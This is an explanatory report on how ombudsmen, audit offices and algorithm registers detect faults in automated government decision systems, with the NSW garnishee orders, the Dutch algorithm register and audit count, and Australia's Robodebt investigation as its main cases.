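# What standing oversight bodies for automated government decisions have actually caught

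## What the oversight bodies are and what counts as catching a fault

Governments use software to stop benefits, claim debts, choose people for fraud checks and set how much care someone receives. Some of these systems require an official to sign what the software proposes, while others run without any official looking at the individual case. Noticing unlawful or unfair results is largely the job of standing oversight bodies, which are permanent public institutions independent of the agencies they examine. The best known are ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public agencies, and audit offices, which check government spending and performance. Data protection authorities, equality bodies and inspectorates also do this work. Royal commissions, courts and journalists have exposed faulty systems too, but a royal commission ends when it has reported, and courts and journalists have no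 duty to look for faults.

One such system operated in New South Wales, Australia, where Revenue NSW collects the state's taxes and fines. The agency issued garnishee orders, which oblige a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. A young pregnant woman with two small children lost access to her only source of income when her bank complied with one of these orders, according to WSWS (2022), a socialist news site citing the Sydney Morning Herald. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) reports that Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the 2010–11 financial year and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. By then, software selected the debtors and sent the large banks a file every night. Debtors received general warnings with their fines but no notice of the order itself, before or after, so they typically found out when money was missing.

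People complained to the state's ombudsman about empty accounts, and his staff did not know at first that software was behind the problem. "These people were not complaining to us about the use of automation," the ombudsman, Paul Miller, said later (Information Age, *NSW bank raiding AI was unlawful*).

### Automated decisions and their faults

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles before an official signs it. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, software can make the decision, recommend one, supply a summary or preliminary assessment, or establish some of the facts, for instance by matching a person's records against another agency's data.

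Many laws are narrower. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that since February 2026, people in Britain have had special safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person took a meaningful part in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

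An official's role in an automated decision can be very small. In March 2019 Revenue NSW began to require a staff member to approve each day's batch of garnishee orders. The staff member looked at a report with red and green lights. On one day in March 2020, the report covered 7,386 people. The report tested criteria that the selection software had already applied, so a red light could appear only if there was a coding error or the report's criteria did not match the software's. Senior barristers who advised the NSW Ombudsman doubted that approving orders on a green light amounted to deciding anything.

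Most of the technology is simple. A rules-based program follows instructions such as "if the documents show that the applicant is over 18, approve the payment". A machine-learning model infers its rule from past cases. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), Australia's Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a model that would learn from earlier applications whether a new one serves a charitable purpose, and warns that even programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. The department says most of the federal government's systems are relatively simple and rules-based. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a 2023 survey of state agencies. Of the 99 systems that the researchers could classify by technology, 45 used structured decision-making, the most common type, and full automation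 was rare among the systems they followed up.

Revenue NSW had both kinds. Its software ran more than 130 fixed rules, and from September 2018 a learned model estimated how likely each debtor was to be vulnerable, for example through illness, homelessness or hardship. The model excluded anyone who scored 35 per cent or more from the garnishee process. The headline in Information Age called the system AI, but the rules that had emptied people's accounts used no machine learning. An oversight body that searched only for AI would have missed them. In the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, Australia's information commissioner therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automation they use, down to simple calculators.

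An automated decision can be faulty even when its result is correct. State law provided that an authorised person "may" make a garnishee order, but only if satisfied that enforcement was permissible. "May" usually signals a discretion, which is a legal power to choose between outcomes rather than a duty to reach one. Between early 2016 and March 2019, no authorised person formed a view or made a choice, so the barristers considered the process unlawful. The orders would have lacked a lawful decision-maker even if every debt had been correct.

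Other faults lie in the output. The Attorney-General's Department names coding errors that misstate the law and models that pick up bias from their training data. Software can also keep applying an old rule after parliament has changed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman took the title of its report on job seekers' cancelled payments from this problem, and Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises the report. Lawyers, statisticians and programmers would each probably notice a different one of these faults.

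### The bodies and their powers

Powers vary from country to country, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Body | What starts its work | What it may see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | A complaint, or the ombudsman's own initiative | The agency's files and its answers to questions | Recommend, and report to parliament |
| Audit office | Its own programme of audits | The agency's records, accounts and systems | Recommend, and report to parliament or a council |
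| Data protection authority | A complaint, a report of a data breach, or its own inquiry | How the agency collects and uses personal data | Usually order and fine |
| Equality body | A complaint of discrimination, or its own inquiry | What the parties submit; in some countries also documents it demands | Usually conciliate, give an opinion or recommend |
| Inspectorate | Its inspection programme, or an incident | Files and working practice in one sector | Report and recommend; in some sectors order |
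| Algorithm register | An agency's decision, or duty, to add an entry | Only what agencies write | Nothing: it is a published list |

An ombudsman can investigate without a complaint, a power described in the NSW Ombudsman's *Casebook July 2024* (2024). Such own-motion investigations suit software well because a single inquiry can cover every decision a program has made. But an ombudsman usually cannot compel an agency to make changes. According to *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), for example, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds.

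In New South Wales, the ombudsman can also send an agency formal comments, which are milder than a recommendation. The ombudsman uses them to say that the agency should act, without finding that it did anything wrong. Some ombudsmen watch a single agency. Australia's Tax Ombudsman, for example, examined how the tax office guards against bias and concluded that the office must do more (Brownlee, *Tax Ombudsman releases review on ATO bias risk*, 2026).

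Audit offices choose their own subjects, so they may examine a system that has drawn no complaints. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), for example, has listed *Aged care single assessment system* as a possible audit. In that system, a rules-based algorithm sorts older people into funding levels. But auditors often ask whether an agency managed a system well, which can leave open whether the system treated a given person lawfully.

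Data protection authorities are the most likely to have the power to stop a system on their own. But their remit is personal data, and a program can handle data properly while misapplying benefits law. Equality bodies have trouble proving discrimination by software because it shows up in comparisons between groups, and an individual complainant has only one result. Inspectorates know their sector well, but many belong to a ministry, so their independence depends on how separate they are from the agency they inspect.

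Many governments have also created bodies specifically for AI, and these mostly advise. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 30 of the 36 member countries it covers had a regulatory or ethics body for AI. In 27 of those 30, the bodies wrote guidelines or codes of conduct, while auditing and enforcement were less common. Only 11 of the 36 countries audited government AI after it had gone into use, and six had an open algorithm register. General institutions that also oversee hospitals, prisons and parking fines therefore do most of the practical work of catching faults.

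### From the first wrong decision to repair

The path from a fault to its remedy has five stages: the first wrongful decision, a signal that something is wrong, an official finding, a halt, and repair for the people affected. A register can help at the start because outsiders can learn from it that a system exists. An audit office or inspectorate may examine a system before there is any signal. Ombudsmen and equality bodies usually get involved at the signal stage, when somebody complains, and pursue the case to a finding. A data protection authority can also order a halt. The agency itself or a court is nearly always responsible for repair.

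Australia's aged care algorithm has drawn the attention of several bodies at once. The audit office has listed it, and the Australian Human Rights Commission published *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) in April, when the ombudsman had just begun to investigate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October the ombudsman found unreasonable administration.

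Revenue NSW, the New South Wales revenue agency, had been using software to issue garnishee orders since at least January 2016. In August 2016, after complaints and concerns from the ombudsman and others, it began leaving a minimum sum in each account, which was a little over 520 Australian dollars by 2021. The ombudsman's staff learned the extent of the automation during their inquiries and advised the agency to get expert legal advice. When they checked later, the agency had not done so. They then agreed on a description of the system with Revenue NSW and asked their own barristers for an opinion on it, which the NSW Ombudsman published in November 2021.

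The agency had changed the software three times before anyone officially declared it unlawful, and never had to switch it off. According to the NSW Government's summary, the system for fines was unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019, and wrong from then until March 2022, because decision-makers did not have complete information. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* recommended, among other things, a way for officials to see debtors' own submissions before an order goes out. The government committed to carrying out all the recommendations.

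Remedies for the people affected are often limited. Under the state's fines law, a debtor in hardship could ask for money back, but the debt remained payable. At the federal level, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) announced a report on how agencies handle payments to people they have wronged.

### Measuring a catch

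Four measures make it possible to compare bodies that work so differently.

The most telling distinction is between discovered and confirmed faults. A body discovers a fault when it identifies it before the agency, the press, a court or a campaigner has pointed it out. It confirms a fault when it officially establishes one that they had already pointed out. Confirmation is valuable because an agency can dismiss a newspaper report more easily than an official one, but a body that only confirms faults depends on others to notice them. A fault can still count as discovered if an affected person complained first. People wrote to the NSW Ombudsman about finding their accounts empty, but it was the ombudsman's staff who questioned whether the software could lawfully issue the orders. On the published record, that legal fault counts as discovered, although the hardship was already apparent.

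Detection delay is the time from the first wrongful decision to the oversight body's finding. For the garnishee orders, it was at least five years and ten months if the published legal opinion counts as the finding, and longer if only the formal report does. But the ombudsman's questions had already prompted the manual approval step in March 2019, so this measure can miss some of the influence a body has before its finding.

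Coverage is the share of systems in use that a body knows of or has examined. It is usually low. Cyber Daily reports that when the NSW Ombudsman had the state's systems mapped, about a quarter of 439 public bodies took part and reported 275 tools, while a search of public sources found 702 more possible ones.

The consequence is whether the agency halted the system, changed it, compensated the people it had harmed, or did nothing. A promise to act does not count as a consequence. In the DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the head of Australia's employment department accepted the recommendations on job seekers' payments that concerned the department. This is a step towards a consequence, but the department still has to change the software or refund people.

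### Why annual reports do not yield a detection rate

Oversight bodies publish figures related to how many faults they find, but nobody can calculate what share they catch because nobody knows how many exist. An ombudsman who reports five faulty systems in a year may have caught five out of six or five out of five hundred. Auditing randomly chosen systems could narrow the range, but the bodies choose cases based on seriousness, public interest or the number of complaints.

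Even the count of faults caught is incomplete, because most complaints to the NSW Ombudsman never become formal investigations. The office settles them as early as it can, and its casebooks present examples from which other agencies might learn. The garnishee case nearly ended with such a settlement. Once Revenue NSW had dealt with the hardship, the ombudsman discontinued the investigation of those complaints. The office pursued the question of legality only because its staff still had doubts and went back to ask about the legal advice.

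Complaint totals are not a reliable measure of faults. Boughey notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have greatly increased the workload of many complaints bodies, so a rise in complaints may reflect easier drafting as much as worse decisions. A fall can also mislead. Requests for refunds of garnisheed money dropped from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 677 in 2017–18, after Revenue NSW began leaving people some money to live on, but the automated orders were unlawful in both years.

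## Finding the systems: algorithm registers and inventories

An oversight body can look for faults before anyone complains only if it knows which systems exist. It can find out from an algorithm register, which agencies keep adding to, or from an inventory, a count that agencies make once or once a year when a parliament, ministry or auditor asks for it. The Netherlands has tried both, and its national audit office has compared them.

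### What an entry contains and who answers for it

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is a website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. It focuses on "impactful" algorithms, including AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Simple rules-based programs also belong there if they affect people enough.

The Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* describes a questionnaire and scoring tool that probation officers use when they advise judicial authorities. The tool estimates how likely a suspect or convict is to reoffend. The entry lists a category (impactful), a status (in use), a start date (April 2018), an email address and an account of the tool's goal and impact. The "Impact assessment" field, where readers could expect a study of the tool's possible effects on people's rights, says "Field not filled in". The website evidently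 accepts entries with such gaps.

The agency that uses an algorithm writes the register entry and is responsible for its contents. Checking has lagged behind. In September 2025, nearly three years after the register opened, the state secretary responsible for it told parliament that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He or she announced in the same letter that the central government's own audit service would test the quality and completeness of the entries. That service works for the ministries, so it is not a standing oversight body. The data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of risky algorithms since 2023, but the letter did not make it responsible for approving entries.

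An agency that leaves a system out of the register risks little. The state secretary decided against a legal duty to register "for now", so the pressure comes from parliament, which has passed several motions on the subject, and from a yearly progress report. The AI Act separately requires registration, but only for high-risk systems.

Some omissions are legitimate. In a second letter, sent in November 2025, the interior ministry explained that people planning fraud could adapt their behaviour if they knew what a risk profile looks for. An agency may therefore publish only part of an entry, or none of it, if it can justify the exception. Agencies have the best reason to leave out software that picks people for fraud checks, even though it can do serious harm when it is wrong.

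Agencies also overlook systems they don't realise they have. Researchers studied public service providers' use of automated risk selection, in which software chooses the files an official will examine. They suspected that agencies did not recognise all their tools as risk selection, and the government agreed in the interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The providers also said they did not disclose in their decision letters when risk selection had played a part. Someone who receives such a letter has no reason to consult the register or complain about an algorithm.

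### The Dutch count of 2024

*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit), was the first overall count of the AI that Dutch central government bodies said they used. The office had already examined nine algorithms in depth and now wanted a broader view.

The auditors selected 70 organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses, among them the police, the tax administration and the immigration service. Each had to list the AI systems it was using, was trying out or had tried out in the previous five years. The organisations filled in a questionnaire about each system's purpose, status, results and probable risk class under the AI Act. All 70 responded, though three ministries sent a joint reply. The auditors followed up on blank columns and interviewed 11 organisations at length. They did not check whether the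 answers were correct or the lists complete.

The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments and 141 had ended, while the status of five was unknown. Only 22 of the 433, or 5 per cent, were in the register.

That percentage is a harsh measure of the register because nearly a third of the 433 systems had ended, many were internal aids such as transcription software, and agencies had until the end of 2025 to publish the impactful ones. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only 18 per cent of those.

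The auditors also asked whether the organisations had assessed the risks of their systems. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, 132 had a documented risk assessment. The organisations said 81 had none, and they didn't know about the other 74. Some explained that an experiment was too young to assess, which is reasonable if they assess it before using it on real cases. The lack of an assessment is harder to excuse for high-risk systems, a third of which had none. The 132 documented assessments don't prove much either, since some were quick scans and the auditors did not review their content.

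The organisations also assigned the risk classes, putting 155 of the 287 systems in the lowest class, minimal risk, and 30 in the high-risk class. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that agencies have an incentive to choose a lower class because it brings fewer obligations. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and one classed its system as minimal risk, another as limited and the third as high. The difference may be genuine, because the law classifies the use and not the technology, but an outsider can't tell from the label alone.

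The true number of systems is probably higher than 433. Organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current systems from outside suppliers, and one interviewee worried about unknowingly acquiring AI as part of ordinary software. The count also left out military and national security systems, systems that civil servants used on their personal accounts and, most importantly, rules-based programs, such as a decision tree that works out who is entitled to a benefit. It would therefore have missed the fixed rules Revenue NSW used to select debtors in Australia.

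### How far the register has come

The register has grown quickly since then. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), an article on a news site for local government, reported 109 entries in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024. The interior ministry reported 675 at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by that September. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 on 5 June 2026, with 513 organisations signed up.

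Those 1,450 entries do not show that the gap has closed, because the register includes municipalities and rules-based programs, and the audit office's count of 433 systems included neither. In June 2026, Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Gouda had not joined, and Maastricht had joined but published nothing. The dashboard shows zero for both, which could mean that a city has no algorithms worth listing or that nobody has written the entries.

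Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated in December 2024 that the register held 2 per cent of the government's impactful algorithms, much lower than the auditors' figure. If all 675 entries at the turn of the year were impactful, the total would be nearly 34,000. The percentage depends on the group's estimate of the total, which could change greatly with a modest change in what counts as an algorithm.

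An agency's internal list is a more reliable basis for judging how complete its register is. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry, reported that the tax administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39 of them, just under half. Because some were merged, those 39 produced 35 published entries, so a count of entries can understate the number of algorithms. The benefits office, which had been at the centre of a scandal over parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, did not plan to finish its entries until 2026.

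Progress since then has been uneven. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) says its high-risk systems and impactful algorithms have been in the register since the end of 2025. Central government as a whole now has until the end of 2026 to register its risk-selection tools, according to the *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). Most of these tools count as impactful algorithms, which were originally due by the end of 2025.

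### Publication duties in other countries

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires all but the smallest public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. A decision based on an algorithm must also include a notice saying so. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without that notice is void, a much stronger sanction than any attached to the Dutch register. But the law created no central list, so anyone checking whether agencies comply has to search their websites one by one. The Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a group of researchers and activists, began its own inventory in 2024 with about 70 systems. The law also exempts information that would hamper the detection of offences, a common obstacle to disclosing risk scores such as the one used on family benefit claimants.

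Britain uses a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with a short summary for the public and a longer technical section. Since February 2024, government policy, though not statute, has required central departments to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025.

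Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system. In November 2025 the government added a public register of AI, which opened with more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, some still in development. Because the register only covers AI, it leaves out rules-based software, as the Dutch audit office's count does.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and the one released in December 2024 listed more than 1,700. A 2023 California law required the state's technology department to compile a narrower inventory, limited to high-risk automated decision systems. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none had any. Yet the state's prison service used scores that estimate the risk of reoffending, and its unemployment office had used software to flag suspect claims. The state bodies had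 judged for themselves whether their systems met the definition, and the department reported their answers.

Staff at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found 64 federal statutes that allow computer programs to make decisions, and 23 agencies that could use those powers. In October 2025 they searched each agency's website to see whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if the agency was using them.

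The tax office, the benefits agency Services Australia, and the departments of veterans' affairs and health said that they automate decisions, but none of the four explained clearly how. Nine other agencies mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy or guidelines on the subject, although one referred to a policy that the reviewers could not find.

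An agency that disclosed no automation was not necessarily hiding any, since it may never have used its power to automate. The reviewers did not ask agencies whether they had, but looked for outside evidence. In one case, an official note accompanying a regulation showed that a regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. In an AI statement on its website, the regulator said it did not use AI for compliance or other decisions without human oversight. That may well have been true, but the statement did not disclose the fee calculator.

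The commissioner considers automation part of the operational information that agencies already have to publish under freedom of information law. She had never included this in her guidelines, and has promised to correct them. Under the same law, a person must not suffer any disadvantage from a rule that an agency failed to publish if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule. This could help someone contest a decision, but they would first have to discover the rule. The commissioner's report does not help them do that, because it does not name the agencies that fell short.

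### Estimating what is missing from two lists

Nobody has a complete list of systems to check a register against. Two incomplete lists can still give a rough estimate of the total, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more fish and see what share are marked. If a tenth are, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

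For software, list A might be the register and list B a collection of systems that researchers found in contracts and court cases. The formula is:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

In an invented example, a register lists 60 systems, researchers independently find 40, and 12 systems are on both lists. The register includes 12 of the researchers' 40, or 30 per cent. If it includes the same share of all systems, there are 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 in total. The two lists together name 88 different systems, so about 112 are on neither.

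The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not make a system more or less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue. When a scandal puts a system in the newspapers and also pushes the agency to register it, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. With 24 shared systems instead of 12, the total in the example falls to 100. When journalists look for systems that an agency has not registered, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. With only four shared systems, it rises to 600.

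Researchers may also count one system as two, and miss an overlap, if the register lists it under its project name and a contract uses the supplier's name. Both lists must cover the same agencies, period and kind of software. No formula can account for a secret fraud model that has no chance of appearing on either list.

The Dutch figures are almost enough to estimate how many AI systems the 70 audited organisations had. The audit office listed 433 systems, 22 of which were in the register, but the estimate also requires the total number of AI systems the register then held from those organisations. If it held only those 22, the estimate would be 433, meaning the audit office's list was complete. Each further entry that an organisation had published but not reported to the auditors would add about 20 to the estimate, so ten would raise it to roughly 630. Even then, the estimate would probably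 be too low, because the same organisations supplied both lists and may have forgotten the same systems both times.

The Australian review does contain all the numbers for the formula, though they are very small. In the OAIC's results table, four agencies disclosed automation, six had outside evidence of it, and three were on both lists. The formula gives 4 × 6 ÷ 3 = 8 agencies, one more than the seven already visible. This estimate is weak, partly because the review's text counts two undisclosed users where the table shows three, and using two would lower the estimate to about seven. The reviewers also describe the outside search as a check on agencies that had not disclosed, so they may have searched less thoroughly for the four that had. Large agencies such as the tax office attract more attention and have more staff to write about their systems, which also pushes the estimate down. About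 eight of the 23 agencies is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Whether an entry can expose a fault

OxRec, the Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, offers a rough test of how much a register helps to detect faults. The probation service last changed OxRec's register entry on 15 December 2025. Two months later, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reported several flaws in the service's most important algorithms. In one of them the formulas had been swapped, which by the inspectorate's calculations led to a wrong risk estimate in about a quarter of recommendations. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid intends to bring OxRec back into use once the service has made all the improvements.

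The entry probably didn't prompt this investigation. Two months is a short time to plan, carry out and publish an inspection, although an older version of the entry may have existed. In its full report, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points to earlier Dutch scandals over algorithms and to the vulnerability of suspects, prisoners and asylum seekers. Because it supervises probation, it would probably have known about the tool anyway. A reader also couldn't have spotted the error from a description of the tool's goal and impact, because finding it required redoing the calculations.

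Defenders of registers can reply that this asks too much of a register, which is meant only to help people who investigate. ICTU's *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the interior ministry, describes the register's purpose as letting citizens, organisations and the media follow the government critically and check whether it obeys the law. The ministry says supervisors and researchers increasingly use the register too.

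Even a thin register entry can help an auditor. A start date shows how long a fault may have gone unnoticed, which for OxRec could be almost eight years if the formulas were wrong from the beginning. An empty impact assessment field is a good reason to ask the agency whether it ever made one, and an auditor could ask every agency with the same gap. Auditors could also draw a random sample from the register to estimate how common faults are. But the sample would omit the fraud models that agencies withhold and the tools they have not recognised. To include those, auditors would need the agencies' internal lists, such as the tax administration's list of 84, and the power to see information that is not public.

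## Recognising a fault in complaints: two ombudsman investigations of 2017

An oversight body that has no list of systems, or a list that reveals little, depends on complaints to notice a fault. In 2017 two ombudsmen published investigations, prompted by complaints, into schemes that later became national scandals. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, examined a programme, popularly known as Robodebt, that used software to claim debts from current and former benefit recipients. The Dutch National Ombudsman examined why about 232 families had suddenly lost their childcare benefit. Both reports were critical, but the harm continued for another two years.

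### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office's records usually give only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, had compared its own records with the tax office's since 2004. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), described how staff used to follow up the differences. The comparison produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 riskiest. They asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under the guidelines, they could spread a yearly figure over the fortnights only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the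 real amounts.

Under Robodebt, the department stopped sending the request to the employer. It wrote to people about a discrepancy and asked them to check their income online. If someone did not reply, left fortnights blank or confirmed the yearly total, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, a method called income averaging. Officers began doing this by hand in July 2015, and the fully automated version started in September 2016. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

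An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows what could go wrong. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient may earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work, correctly reports no income and receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. Her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year. The software then calculates:

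- average pay: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due at that pay: $500 − ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $50
- supposed overpayment: ($500 − $50) × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing, but averaging has assigned half her wages to months when she was unemployed. The software could automatically add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the claim to $6,435.

Averaging can also work in a recipient's favour. Someone who earns $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $50 in the first, but the average of $100 is within the free amount, so the software would find no overpayment. In both examples the annual total is right, but the fortnightly figures that the law required are wrong.

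### What the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined

The ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, the independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2023) recalled raising the scheme with the ombudsman and ministers as early as 2016, after distressed constituents contacted him. Newspapers were also covering the debts by the time the ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation on 10 January 2017.

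Glenn's staff investigated individual complaints, visited the department, read its planning documents and spoke to legal advice services and other oversight bodies. They did not examine the policy behind the scheme. Many of their findings concerned the letters. Before 20 January 2017, these did not give the number of the department's compliance helpline or explain that people could ask for more time. They asked people to "confirm" their income, so a person could reasonably think that confirming a correct yearly total would settle the matter. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before, and those people first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

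The report also criticised the burden of proof the department had placed on recipients. People had to find evidence of wages earned up to six or seven years earlier, though the tax office required those with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some former employers had closed. Glenn considered the burden unfair to people who could not get the evidence, because they lacked the department's power to demand it.

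Glenn's office got some quick results. At a briefing on 6 January it recommended adding the helpline number to the letters, and the number was there two weeks later. The department also extended the deadline for replies, began sending first letters by registered post and restricted the automatic recovery fee. In April he made eight recommendations, all of which the department accepted. They included explaining averaging in the letters, with a warning that it could make a debt less accurate, and evaluating the system before expanding it.

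For seven of the complaints it describes, the report gives both the original debt and the amount after staff reassessed it. These debts fell from a total of $20,689 to $1,717, and three were reduced to zero. The cases show that the system could produce large false debts, but not what share of all debts was wrong, because people who complain are not a random sample.

Yet Glenn said he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). By that definition, the $5,850 debt in the example would also be accurate. He rejected claims of a 20 per cent error rate because the figure counted people who received a letter, explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt. He was right about what the figure measured, but it left out people who never replied and received debts they did not owe. The department told him it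 had not modelled how many debts were too high.

### The missing legal question

The report set out nearly everything a reader needed to doubt that the debts were lawful. An appendix explained that the law tests income each fortnight and that tax data normally lack this detail. It quoted the department's guideline, which warned that averaging could give wrong results and that a debt needed supporting evidence. But Glenn did not ask in the report whether an average could count as that evidence.

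The ombudsman's staff had raised the legal question at the start. According to notes of the January briefing, reproduced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department was to send the legal provision that it said allowed averaging, and the ombudsman's staff were to ask their own acting counsel how to interpret the law. Ten days later a department official told a colleague that the ombudsman's staff were "comfortable with the policy position" and would focus on implementation. This is the department's account of the meeting, but the published report did focus on implementation.

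The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, already had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. Its staff had warned in early 2015 that the plan would require new legislation. The March 2015 proposal to cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In January 2017, while the ombudsman was asking questions, an official asked the department's lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer who took the request later testified that the official had told her the department needed a legal justification.

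The second advice supported averaging. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the advice cited no legislation or case law and was "obviously inconsistent" with the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a temporary public inquiry, concluded that the second advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

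The ombudsman's office eventually received both pieces of advice in a combined document, with an explanation that the departments had changed the plan after 2014, so the older advice was about a different proposal. The Royal Commission found this explanation false. The department had withheld the 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that it was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a permanent federal body, later investigated the officials. In March 2026 it found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of the department, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. It cleared another official whom the Royal Commission had also accused of misleading the ombudsman.

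The ombudsman's own explanation focuses on this deception. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the office says it formally requested legal advice and other documents, and the department withheld some of them. But Glenn accepted that he could have done more. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports his testimony that he had doubted the department's advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality that the final version left out.

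The withheld instructions are therefore only a partial explanation. Glenn's office had two conflicting opinions from the same department, the later one dating from the investigation. *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, argues that the ombudsman should have used the full range of his powers and sought independent legal advice. The Royal Commission also criticised the decision not to get outside advice. The New South Wales ombudsman later sought such advice from barristers about the automated garnishee orders.

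The report's own figures also cast doubt on the claim that averaging was a last resort. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those chose to proceed with the tax office's data. If the department used the same data for everyone who stayed silent, about 80 per cent of the cases rested on it. AUSPUBLAW's *Commissioner Holmes’ Revolution* says the scheme's defenders presented averaging as an unfortunate result of people not responding, when officials had planned on it from the start.

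### How the report helped Robodebt survive

The department had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the ombudsman's report. The Royal Commission found that the report's silence and lack of clarity had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). Those responsible for the scheme could answer critics by pointing to an independent investigation that had not called it unlawful.

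Glenn wrote in his report that the software's rules for leave payments, allowances and other unusual income captured "the legislative and policy requirements". The separate passage on averaging did not contain that assurance. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission still summarised the report as a determination that the scheme complied with legislative and policy requirements, citing the page that contains the sentence on unusual income.

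In April 2019, the ombudsman's office followed up on its Robodebt investigation to check whether the department had carried out the eight recommendations. It reported "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). None of the recommendations had questioned the department's right to average income. Groves (2025) notes that the Royal Commission heavily criticised both investigations.

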